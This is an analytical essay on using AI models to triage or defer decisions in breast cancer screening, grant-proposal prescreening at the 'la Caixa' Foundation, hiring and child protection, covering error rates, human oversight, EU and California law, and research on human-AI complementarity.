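*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms from Norway. Moshina and colleagues propose that a model read every scan first and send only the high-risk ones to a radiologist. They estimate that this would reduce human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

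If screening normally finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the programme would miss about 16 of the 600 cancers it would otherwise find among 100,000 women, or roughly one for every 4,300 unread scans. This counts only cancers that radiologists caught and the model would have cleared. It leaves out cancers that radiologists missed but the model might have caught, so the net effect could be better than this estimate.

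The number of missed cancers depends heavily on where the programme sets the threshold. A programme that used MASAI's version of Transpara and left the lowest-scoring 90% of scans unread would miss the 10% to 13% of screen-detected cancers that score below 10. If one radiologist read those scans, many of these cancers could still be found.

An increase as small as the Norwegian one would be very hard to measure in a trial. If all 16 missed cancers later appeared as interval cancers, the interval cancer rate would rise from 1.76 to about 1.92 per 1,000. A trial would need more than a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, compared with about 53,000 per group in MASAI. A trial of ordinary size could rule out a large increase in interval cancers, but not one this small.

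Random audits have the same difficulty. If radiologists read 10,000 of the scans the model had cleared, they would expect to find only two or three cancers. A programme would need to keep auditing for years. It should also check promptly for any sudden increase in the cancers found, which could mean that new equipment or a software update had distorted the model's scores.

### The British trial

In November 2026 the National Health Service (NHS) began inviting women to a much larger trial called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). The trial has nearly 700,000 participants over three years and a budget of £10 million, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Recruitment began in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites.

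EDITH does not test unread scans either. Peter Johnson, NHS England's national clinical director for cancer, promises that "every scan will still be seen by a specialist". The official registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women and describes three arrangements. Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of them:

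- Two experts read each scan, as they do now.
- One expert reads each scan and the model then acts as the second reader.
- The model reads first. One expert reads a scan if the model rates the likelihood of cancer as low, and two read it if the likelihood is high.

When readers disagree, a third expert or a panel decides. In the triage group, scans with a very high score always go to this stage, even if both experts would clear them. As in MASAI, the model can remove a human reading but can't recall anyone by itself. But when the model is the second reader and both it and the expert rate a scan normal, one human opinion is enough to clear the woman.

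Comparing the two AI groups should show whether a model is more useful before or after the first expert reads. The comparison won't fully separate the effects of triage and advice, because experts in the triage group know the model's decision when they read.

The trial's goal is to detect at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading, with no more than two additional recalls per 1,000. The researchers will do the main analysis before they have complete data on interval cancers, which they will follow for at least three years. The first results could therefore show that a model finds more cancers without showing that fewer women are later diagnosed with one that screening missed.

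The NHS trial of AI in breast cancer screening may eventually free up radiologists, but it won't relieve the current shortage. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, warns in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* that over one in five breast radiology staff will reach retirement by 2030.

### Would the Swedish result hold elsewhere?

MASAI used one AI product, one make of mammography machine and one reading centre, so other hospitals might get different results. The choice of product may matter less, because good products now rank scans about equally well. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares four systems on Norwegian data. Each system scored a woman with cancer higher than a woman without it about 92% or 93% of the time.

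Hospitals may need different thresholds even when ranking ability is similar. In the Norwegian study, the older version of one product gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. If a programme read only the scans with the top score, it would miss 12.9% of those cancers with the older version and 6.5% with the newer one. A hospital therefore needs to check its deferral rule on its own scans, and again after each update.

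The EDITH trial should provide better evidence on this. Its researchers will randomly assign one approved AI tool to each centre and plan to compare the tools on the same scans near the end of the trial. Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of its leaders, told LBC that her team had already tested four systems for accuracy.

A second concern is that the Swedish radiologists were unusually experienced. Fourteen of the 16 had read screening mammograms for more than five years, and 11 read over 5,000 scans a year. Only those with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. Experience matters more under single reading because no second reader can catch a mistake.

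In retrospective tests on the English data, CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every radiologist, including those whose decisions it had not learned from. But these tests used past readings, so they don't show whether a less experienced radiologist would rely too much on the model's marks. EDITH will record readers' experience, time on task and the length of each batch. Until those results are available, a hospital that adopts the Swedish rule should probably also adopt its restriction on who may read alone.

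### Are the additional cancers worth finding?

Screening can harm women by finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery and other treatment the women did not need. A model that finds more cancers could increase overdiagnosis.

The trial's sensitivity figures can't settle this because researchers calculate sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. That total was about 420 in the AI-supported group (338 screen-detected and about 82 interval cancers) and about 355 in the other group (262 and about 93).

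Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Apart from chance, the difference of 65 therefore represents cancers in the double-reading group that were still undiagnosed at the end of follow-up. Some would have become dangerous later, and others might never have. If all 65 were harmless, the fair comparison would be 82 missed cancers against 93, out of about 355 in each group, and the advantage in sensitivity would be about 3 percentage points instead of 6.7.

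The types of the 76 additional cancers suggest that many of them mattered. Fifty-three were invasive, meaning that they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the place where they started. About half of these were high-grade. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be overdiagnosed.

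However, only 21 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the more aggressive subtypes. Most of the rest were probably luminal A, a subtype that tends to grow slowly.

Gommers and colleagues also report fewer dangerous interval cancers in the AI-supported group than in the double-reading group. The AI-supported group had 38 that were larger than 2 centimetres or more advanced, compared with 48, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59. These differences would be expected if the model helped radiologists find such cancers earlier, but the numbers are so small that the differences could be due to chance. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel concludes that the additional cancers detected suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That conclusion is plausible but more confident than the data justify.

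The next round of screening could provide better evidence. If the model helped find cancers early, women in the AI-supported group should have fewer cancers left to find when they return. If it mostly found cancers that would never have caused symptoms, they should have about as many as the other women. EDITH's researchers plan to measure this after three years.

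## What happens when a model screens applications before a panel does?

Funders and employers have no equivalent of the cancer registries, so a model that screens applications can make mistakes that nobody ever discovers.

Most research funders have been cautious about using models to screen applications. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) reports that funders in China, Russia, Canada and Norway use software to find suitable reviewers, and that the American and Australian agencies it discusses prohibit generative AI in peer review. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona, however, uses a model to identify proposals that should not reach peer review.

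### How the foundation screens proposals

The foundation's main biomedical programme offers three-year grants of up to €1 million to researchers in Spain and Portugal, and funds only about 5% of proposals. Outside experts score each proposal from 1 to 8, and a selection committee interviews the applicants with the best scores. Since 2023, a model has screened the proposals before the outside experts see them.

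The model consists of three language models built for biomedical text and trained on the full texts of past proposals and the scores that reviewers gave them. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues explain that the training data included proposals at every level, although Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a summary of a *Nature* news story, describes the data as successful applications. The models don't receive the applicants' names or institutions.

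Each model sorts a proposal into one of three classes. In 2023, the bottom class was for proposals likely to score below 5.54 and the top class for those likely to score above 6.19. The system flags a proposal only if all three models independently put it in the bottom class. Two of the models are versions of the same model and probably share some mistakes, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated models would be.

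Two experts who have served on earlier selection committees then check each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, the proposal goes to full peer review with the others. This limits the model more than the one-sided rules described earlier, because the model can't approve or reject a proposal by itself. As in the Swedish mammography trial, its output determines how much expert attention a case gets.

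The models predict reviewers' scores, which are an imperfect guide to who wins a grant. In the 2020 round, proposals moved an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between peer review and the interviews, compared with about 3.97 if the committees had ranked them at random. Reviewers' scores were therefore almost useless for ranking the proposals that reached interview. They may still help identify the weakest proposals, which is an easier task, but this result is a reason not to use such a model on stronger ones.

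### What the trial run found

In 2022 the foundation ran the models in the background while all 546 proposals went through the usual process. This is the best evidence about the system because the foundation could see how the flagged proposals did in that process.

All three models flagged 116 proposals. The two experts would have kept 30 of them and confirmed the rejection of the other 86. One of those 86 won a grant. At a success rate of 5%, a random selection of 86 proposals would have included about four winners, so the models do seem to flag weaker proposals. But the sample is small, and the true share of winners could be anywhere from almost zero to about 6%.

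The human check probably did worse than the foundation had hoped. None of the 30 proposals the experts rescued reached an interview, and they missed the one that deserved rescuing. The foundation had also given them 13 proposals that none of the models had voted to flag, and told them the pile included both kinds. The experts would have rejected one of those 13, and it also won a grant.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged | Rescued | Rejected | Share of flags rescued |
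|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial run) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 (hypothetical) | 26% |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 36% |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 38% |

"la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* confirms that 76 of 714 proposals in 2025 were rejected after an AI flagged them and two evaluators agreed, and that the other 638 went to peer review. The counts of 122 flagged proposals and 46 rescued ones come from Briefly and are consistent with the official total of 76 rejections.

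In 2023, when the system was in live use, one of the 35 rescued proposals reached an interview but didn't win a grant. Over the two rounds, 65 rescued proposals led to one interview and no grants. About 80 proposals reach interview each year, and at the usual rate 65 proposals would have led to about ten interviews.

### Why the rescue rate is not an error rate

Experts rescued 38% of the proposals the models flagged in 2025, but that is not the models' error rate, because the foundation rescues a proposal if even one of two experts doubts the flag. If each expert independently doubted 21% of the flags, this rule would rescue 38% of the flagged proposals. If both experts had to agree on a rescue, only about 4% would be rescued, even though the models' accuracy and each expert's rate of doubt would be the same.

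The rescue rate also depends on the experts' instructions. After the trial run, the foundation accepted that it had to tell the experts clearly that rejecting a good proposal is a much worse mistake than sending a poor one to review. That may be why the rescue rate rose from 26% to 36%, though the models and the proposals also changed between rounds. A fall could mean that the models had improved or that the experts had stopped reading carefully.

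To calculate an error rate for 2025, the foundation would need to know how many of the 46 rescued proposals did well and how many of the 76 rejected ones would have done. It can get the first number from peer review, but the second is unknown because the rejected proposals never went to full review, which is the selective-labels problem. The foundation could estimate the second number only by sending some of the 76 to full review anyway.

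The rescue rate also doesn't measure how many weak proposals the models miss. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues estimate that immature proposals still make up about 30% of the total at the peer-review stage. Requiring a flag from only one model would catch more of them, and in 2022 would have flagged 216 proposals instead of 116. In 2023, only one of the proposals flagged by just one or two models reached an interview, and it did not win a grant. The foundation could perhaps loosen its rule without losing many winners, but the experts would have far more proposals to check.

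### The critics' case and the foundation's reply

The main objection, as summarised by the research policy news site Science|Business, is that language models do not understand proposals and cannot explain their decisions. They check statistically whether a proposal's wording resembles that of earlier ones, so an original project could look like a bad one.

The foundation concedes that the models may flag good proposals because they are unusual, but says the human experts are there to catch such mistakes. The trial run casts doubt on this, because the experts would have rejected two winning projects, both very different from those that usually succeed in the programme. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but critics had predicted this kind of mistake, and the experts made it as well as the models. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, cites 2026 evidence from a national funding programme in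 India that automated screening can exclude promising proposals before any expert sees them.

At a workshop the foundation held after the trial, the experts worried that knowing a proposal had been flagged would prejudice them. The foundation answered that hiding the flag would force them to read every proposal as thoroughly as a peer reviewer, which would defeat the purpose. It also argued that the experts have little reason to go along with the models, because a mistaken rescue does little harm. That is true for the foundation, but an expert may still find it easier to agree with a flag than to disagree with it. Mixing in a few unflagged proposals, as the foundation did in the trial, would leave the experts less sure that any given proposal is weak.

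Another worry was that models trained on past reviews would learn the reviewers' prejudices. An analysis before the trial found no systematic bias by gender or geography in earlier rounds. In 2025, the screening stage removed 38 of 316 proposals led by women (12%) and 37 of 395 led by men (9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the end of the process, 8 of the women and 26 of the men had won grants, a wider gap that is harder to attribute to chance. (These counts imply success rates of 2.5% and 6.6%, but the foundation's page gives 4.7% and 5.0%.) If women's proposals also scored lower in peer review, for whatever reason, the next version of the models will learn from those scores.

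The foundation also retrains the models every year. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect proposals rejected at screening to count as examples of the bottom class, although those proposals have no review scores. This is the retraining problem described earlier, and the foundation could reduce it by sending a small random sample of flagged proposals to peer review anyway.

Many of the experts also doubted that the saving was worth the effort. In 2025 each proposal in peer review had at least three reviewers, so rejecting 76 early saved at least 228 full reviews. But checking 122 flags took 244 shorter readings. If a short reading takes a quarter as long as a full review, the net saving is about 167 reviews, or 8% of the 2,142 that the "la Caixa" Foundation would otherwise have needed. Even the 228 reviews come to less than one for each of the 284 reviewers. The foundation replies that any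 reduction helps, that reviewers had complained about receiving immature proposals, and that larger funders could save more. It also reports that applications rose from 580 in 2024 to 714 in 2025.

Some experts suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the first screening. The foundation rejected this because too many weak proposals still pass, and because it considers the interviews essential. Inés Bouzón-Arnáiz, who works on the scheme at the foundation, told *Nature*, "We are taking away proposals that have no chance of being finally selected." "Very little chance" would be more accurate, given the project that won a grant in 2022.

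### What a rejection now costs

When the foundation introduced the system, rejection kept an applicant out of one round. In their 2024 paper, Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, who include foundation staff and people from the companies that built the system, called the lack of an appeal their major point of concern. They argued that applicants needed an appeal because the two experts read only superficially and have an incentive to agree with the models.

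The 2026 rules made the consequences more serious. According to fundsforNGOs, a grant-listing site, the call again combined an algorithm with two human evaluators. Under "la Caixa" Foundation's *Convocatoria 2026* (2025), if a proposal fails this stage, neither its leader nor the principal investigators at its partner organisations may lead a proposal in the next round. A consortium can include up to five research organisations, so one confirmed flag can bar five people. "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) applies the ban to people rejected in 2026 and says the same rule will apply in the following round. Neither foundation document mentions AI when describing the check.

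The 2026 rules impose the same ban on anyone whose proposal scores below 5.50 in peer review, which is almost exactly the cutoff for the models' bottom class in 2023. The foundation therefore treats a predicted low score, confirmed by two quick readings, as equivalent to a real low score from a full review by at least three reviewers.

The ban may reduce the number of weak proposals, since researchers will think harder before they submit one. But it also makes a false flag more harmful, which is a reason to flag fewer proposals. Suppose the foundation counted a wrongly rejected proposal as a loss of 20 full reviews before the ban and 40 after it. A flag that saves three reviews would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake was below 7.5%, compared with 15% before. Allowing appeals would reduce that harm, and only applicants who believed they had a case would use them.

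Explanations could also help applicants. The foundation can already show how a proposal's estimated quality changes when the models read it without one section, such as the work plan. Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025), in *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*, list plans to explain the models' flags better and to give the public access to the algorithm. Applicants could then test their drafts before submitting. Some would improve their projects, but others would only improve their wording, and the more applicants did that, the less the absence of a flag would indicate about a project's quality.

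### Written reasons can weaken the check

Explanations can hinder the people who check a model's recommendations. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations. The 228 participants, 72 of them experts, made about 3,000 decisions in screening 48 proposals from a health competition.

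One group worked without AI, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with written reasons. Participants with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendation than those without AI, and the effect was strongest when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal.

Both groups with AI screened better than the group without it, as measured against in-depth assessments by experts. The written reasons made people more likely to follow the recommendation but didn't improve their decisions any further. In an earlier version of the paper, participants judging subjective criteria followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they came with reasons, but the reasons made no clear difference on objective criteria, which participants could check for themselves.

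Lane and colleagues also warn that persuasive reasons may lead people to reject more of the proposals with the highest potential. A fluent paragraph about an unclear work plan gives a hurried reader a reason to reject the proposal, and accepting that reason is easier than looking for reasons in the proposal's favor.

This matters for the foundation's plan to explain flags to its experts. Reviewers most need to disagree with the models when they are reading an unusual project, and the quality of such a project is a subjective question. It would be safer for the experts to record their own opinions before seeing the explanation. The explanation could still go to the applicant, who has every reason to look for faults in it.

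### What hiring experiments add

Employers have used models to screen applicants for longer than funders have. Bo Cowgill's working paper *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) describes an experiment that predates large language models but remains useful because it followed applicants through interviews and into the job. An algorithm ranked applicants for white-collar jobs. Those it rated highly enough were randomly assigned either to get an interview automatically or to go through the usual screening by people.

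The candidates the algorithm selected were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. Those hired were also more productive. Most of the gain came from applicants without the usual credentials, such as attendance at an elite college or a referral from an employee.

The algorithm was trained on the company's past decisions, so it could easily have copied the recruiters' preferences. Cowgill argues that it avoided this because the recruiters were inconsistent. Suppose they rejected most applicants from lesser-known colleges but let a few through more or less at random, and those few did well in interviews. A model trained on the interview results can learn that the recruiters were too strict. If the recruiters had rejected every such applicant, the model would have had no results to learn from and would have kept the prejudice. *Hiring as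 Exploration* creates this kind of variation deliberately, rather than relying on recruiters' inconsistency.

The experiment tested a model that could admit applicants, so it provides much less evidence about a model that can reject them, such as the la Caixa system, because no interview will reveal which applicants that model wrongly rejected.

### When several organisations use the same model

A rejected applicant can usually try elsewhere, and another employer may see what the first one missed. That protection weakens if employers buy screening from the same vendor. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call it outcome homogenization when the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. In their experiments, sharing training data between models reliably made this more common.

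Suppose someone applies to five employers, each of which rejects 60% of applicants. If the five decisions are independent, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If all five use the same model with the same threshold and the applicant sends the same résumé, the chance is 60%. Real cases will lie between these figures, because separate recruiters tend to like the same candidates and vendors often adjust a model for each employer.

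No employer can detect this from its own records, because each rejects 60% of applicants in both cases and its model may be equally accurate in both. But under the shared model, many applicants never reach a human reader at any employer.

Random audits would help here too. If a person at each of the five employers read a random 5% of the model's rejections, an applicant the model rejected everywhere would have about a 23% chance of being read by at least one person. The vendor could do better by identifying people its model had rejected several times and asking the next employer to read their applications. Grant applicants may face the same problem if other funders adopt the la Caixa approach, as Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest they could. At present, a researcher whose application the foundation's models misclassify can still apply to a funder where people read every application.

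### The law on rejection without a person

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is online recruitment without human intervention. Refusing a research grant may also qualify, although this is less clear.

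Article 22 allows exceptions if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still put their case, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues rely on the two experts to keep the foundation's system outside Article 22, because a person makes the final decision.

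An organisation can't avoid the article merely by adding a person at the end of the process. The European data-protection authorities' guidelines require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended this reasoning to companies that only supply a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a low score for a woman, and the bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise nobody would have been answerable for the score, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker.

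The court had heard that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A vendor that scores job applicants could be in the same position as SCHUFA if recruiters hardly ever interview anyone with a low score, even though a recruiter formally makes each decision. The la Caixa figures look different, since the experts overturned more than a third of the flags in 2023 and 2025. That share is good evidence that a flag doesn't determine the final decision, although it is sometimes mistaken for a measure of accuracy.

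The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that filter job applications. People who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. These duties were to apply to recruitment systems from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues conclude that grant screening is not on the high-risk list and use the Act's rules on oversight only as a guide.

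California's privacy regulations take a similar approach to businesses that use automated technology for decisions such as hiring. These businesses must comply from January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

### Testing whether the human check works

All these rules specify what a reviewer must be able to do, but none requires evidence that the reviewer's decisions are good, so a review can satisfy the law and still reinstate the wrong applicants. In the 2022 trial, the la Caixa experts knew the programme well and had the authority to overrule the models. They did so 30 times but missed the only flagged proposal that won a grant.

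Time is the easiest condition to verify. If a recruiter confirms 200 rejections in an hour, the employer has allowed 18 seconds for each. The organisation should also check how much work it takes a reviewer to disagree. If a rescue requires a written justification and a confirmation takes one click, tired reviewers will confirm. The foundation's rule makes rescues easier, because one expert's doubt is enough and nobody can outvote it.

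An organisation can test whether reviewers recognise good applications by planting some. Suppose the foundation took 20 proposals that had scored well in earlier rounds, and that the experts had not seen before, and added them to the 122 flagged ones. If the experts rescued 8 of the 20 (40%), about the same as their rate for flagged proposals, their doubts would contain almost no information about a proposal's quality. If they rescued 18, the foundation could be fairly confident that they would also rescue most good proposals that the models had flagged by mistake.

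The planted proposals should include several that were unusual for their time, because the models are most likely to flag those wrongly. Adding 20 planted proposals to the 122 real flags would increase the experts' work by about a sixth. That would reduce an already modest saving, and a funder that can't spare the extra time should ask whether the screening is worth doing.

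## Does the combination beat the better of the two alone?

Researchers judge combinations of people and models by two standards. The easier one is whether the combination makes fewer errors than people alone. The harder one, called complementarity, is whether it makes fewer errors than the better of the two alone. If the law requires a person to decide, the easier standard may be the only one that matters. Otherwise the harder standard matters too, because if the model would make fewer errors alone, the organisation is paying for expert involvement that makes its decisions worse.

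The Swedish mammography trial could test only whether the combination beat radiologists alone, because it had no group in which the model decided alone. CoDoC beat both radiologists alone and the model alone on English mammograms, but only in a simulation that used past readings.

Neither standard includes the experts' time. A deferral policy that is exactly as accurate as the funder's panel and cuts the panel's reading by 70% would fail both standards, even though the funder would want it.

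### What complementarity requires

Suppose the panel alone would get 20 of 100 applications wrong and the model alone 15. Whether a combination can do better depends on how far the errors overlap:

| | Little overlap | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 3 | 15 |
| Only the panel wrong | 17 | 5 |
| Only the model wrong | 12 | 0 |
| Both right | 68 | 80 |

A rule that follows either the panel or the model on each application can't avoid the errors they share. With complete overlap they share all 15 of the model's errors, so no such rule can beat the model. With little overlap they share only 3, so a rule that chooses well between them could make fewer errors than the model.

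The rule also has to choose which to follow when the panel and the model disagree, which with little overlap happens on 29 applications. Choosing by coin toss would produce 17.5 errors on average, fewer than the panel but more than the model, so a rule with no skill can meet the easier standard. To beat the model, the rule must pick the right side in at least 18 of the 29 disagreements, since always following the model gets 17 right.

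### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of 5,126 papers, they kept 74 that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

Hedges' g puts the comparisons on one scale by dividing the difference in average performance by the standard deviation of performance among participants. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the combination was 2.3 points less accurate than the better of the two alone.

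On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but it did better than people alone by 0.64. The 0.64 may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that results favouring the combination over people alone were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

The average effect doesn't reliably predict how a particular system will perform, because the underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average. Among 315 comparisons of accuracy in decision tasks, the combination beat the better of the two alone in 140, or 44%.

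Some of this spread comes from the type of task. Tasks in which people chose among options or gave a number averaged −0.27, while tasks in which they wrote or made something averaged +0.19, though that gain could be due to chance. Yes-or-no decisions, the closest match to screening, averaged −0.53. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no detectable difference.

Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered much more. The AI was better alone in 249 of the 370 comparisons, and in those the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. In the other 121, where people were better alone, the combination beat them by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

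They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who gave people the same kind of help on different tasks:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people and the AI erred independently, both would be wrong on about 12% of the reviews and 5% of the birds. Always choosing whichever was right would then beat the better party by about 15 points on reviews and 14 on birds. People working with the AI gained 9 of those 14 points on birds but fell 4 points below the better party on reviews. Assuming independence, the errors on reviews differed enough for complementarity, but people had no way to tell whether they or the AI were wrong on a given review.

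The human baseline in the meta-analysis is the average individual, whereas many screening organisations use committees. A majority vote of three readers is harder to beat than one reader, so an organisation with a good panel needs a stronger result than most of these experiments required. In 65 of the comparisons, the experimenters made up the AI's output instead of using a real system.

### How much of this is about deferral?

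Very little of it is. In more than 95% of the systems, people received the AI's output and then made the final decision, which is advice. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, and only one of those three tested deferral:

- Lee and colleagues had physical therapists correct the AI's analysis of individual patients, after which the AI made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI without their input. This is closer to pooling.
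- Lai and colleagues had people edit summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote alone.
- Hemmer and colleagues trained a model both to classify images and to predict how a person would classify them. It kept the images on which it expected to be the more confident of the two and sent the rest to a person. The combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the model.

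The average effect across these three experiments was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so they don't establish whether deferral helps or hurts. The meta-analysis therefore can't show that deferral fails. It is better evidence about the deferred cases themselves, if the organisation shows its experts the model's score on those cases.

Results may also differ under deferral. When the model is better overall, people who receive its advice can still overrule it on any case, but a deferral rule can limit them to the cases where their record is better. In Hemmer and colleagues' study, people were 8 points less accurate than the model and still raised overall accuracy by 9 points. The organisation needs good data on both parties' errors to set such a rule. If the data are poor, deferral, like advice, can reduce accuracy.

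### Did the participants have a chance to learn?

A participant who never finds out which answers were right can't learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to the same 74 papers and recorded what chances participants had to learn. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 told participants the right answers.

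The combination did worse than the better party alone by 0.17 in studies without feedback and better by 0.12 in studies with it. This difference is suggestive but could be zero. It was larger among studies that also explained the AI's output, where the combination was behind by 0.31 without feedback and ahead by 0.30 with it. Explanations may help only people who can check, over many cases, whether a plausible explanation goes with a right answer. That would also explain why explanations made no difference in the original analysis, which pooled studies with and without feedback.

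This evidence is weak, as Berger and colleagues say. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The +0.30 figure comes from 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. Feedback also doesn't guarantee that the combination will beat the model. The fact-checkers described earlier saw the right answer after every statement, but those who judged every statement themselves with the model's scores in view did no better than the model.

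If the finding holds, grant panels are at a disadvantage because they rarely get such feedback. A panel could still practise on past applications with known results before using a model.

### Child protection: a gain over people alone

The strongest positive result from real work is also about advice. *Better Together* reports a trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They investigate about 30% of the reports. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to a group whose teams could see a risk score or a group whose teams could not.

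The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. It summarised the family's past contact with the agency and did not include the new allegation. Teams could ignore the score, but their notes show they looked at it in at least 73% of cases.

The researchers measured harm with hospital records, which neither the teams nor the algorithm used. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, although that difference alone could be due to chance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the same group (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them. Most other methods gave similar results, and the least favourable had a p-value of 0.10. This is moderately good evidence that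 the scores helped.

The teams became better at telling which children needed a visit for reasons other than a high score. They didn't investigate more families or shift their investigations towards children with high scores, but among the families they investigated, the share of children with injuries rose from 6% to about 11%. Their notes referred more often to custody, siblings and recent changes in the family, and almost all the benefit came from complicated cases. The researchers think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history and left them more time for the new allegation.

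A deferral policy could not have produced that gain, because it would have used the score to take cases away from the teams. The score was useful here as a summary for people who then made their own decisions.

### Would the algorithm have done as well alone?

The trial shows that teams with scores did better than teams without them. Complementarity also requires a comparison with the algorithm alone, which the researchers couldn't test because state law requires an investigation of some reports whatever the score. They estimated the result instead. They assumed that the algorithm would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores, then worked out what would have happened to each child in the group without scores:

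| Team's decision | Algorithm's decision | Assumed harm if the algorithm decided |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | As recorded |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | As recorded |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | As recorded, as if the visit had made no difference |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | As recorded, minus an assumed benefit from the visit |

The third row is biased towards the algorithm because it is based on the assumption that no child suffers when the algorithm cancels a visit the team would have made. The benefit in the last row is unknown, so the researchers tried a range of values, each time using the same value for every child.

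Even on these generous terms, teams with scores did slightly better than the algorithm for any benefit below 1 standard deviation. That range covers the realistic values, since children who went into foster care differed from other children by only about half a standard deviation. But the teams' advantage was well within the range of chance. The abstract's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation" is therefore too strong, because the data are consistent with complementarity but don't establish it.

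The estimate also covers only one algorithm, whose inputs did not include the allegation. The researchers calculated the effect of investigating exactly the 30% of children who later suffered the most harm. That rule is impossible to follow in practice, but it would beat the teams with scores if a visit reduced harm by more than about half a standard deviation, so a better algorithm might also beat them.

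Another of their estimates bears on a deferral rule under which the algorithm would order an investigation for every child who scored 20 and the teams would decide the rest. Without access to scores, teams had passed over some children with a score of 20 whose later harm was 0.6 standard deviations above average. With access, the children they passed over at that score were only 0.1 above average. A mandatory rule might therefore have helped teams that worked without scores, but it would add little for teams that could see them. The estimate comes from a small number of children (p = 0.07).

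An algorithm deciding alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for them.

### Keeping the confident matches and deferring the rest

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) uses a system called CoMatch to test deferral itself, on a task where the decisions depend on one another. In the study, 800 people recruited online assigned patients to appointments in an imaginary hospital, aiming for as many as possible to turn up. Each task had 20 patients and 10 time slots, with two places per slot. Giving a place to one patient takes it away from another, so a rule can't be applied to each patient separately.

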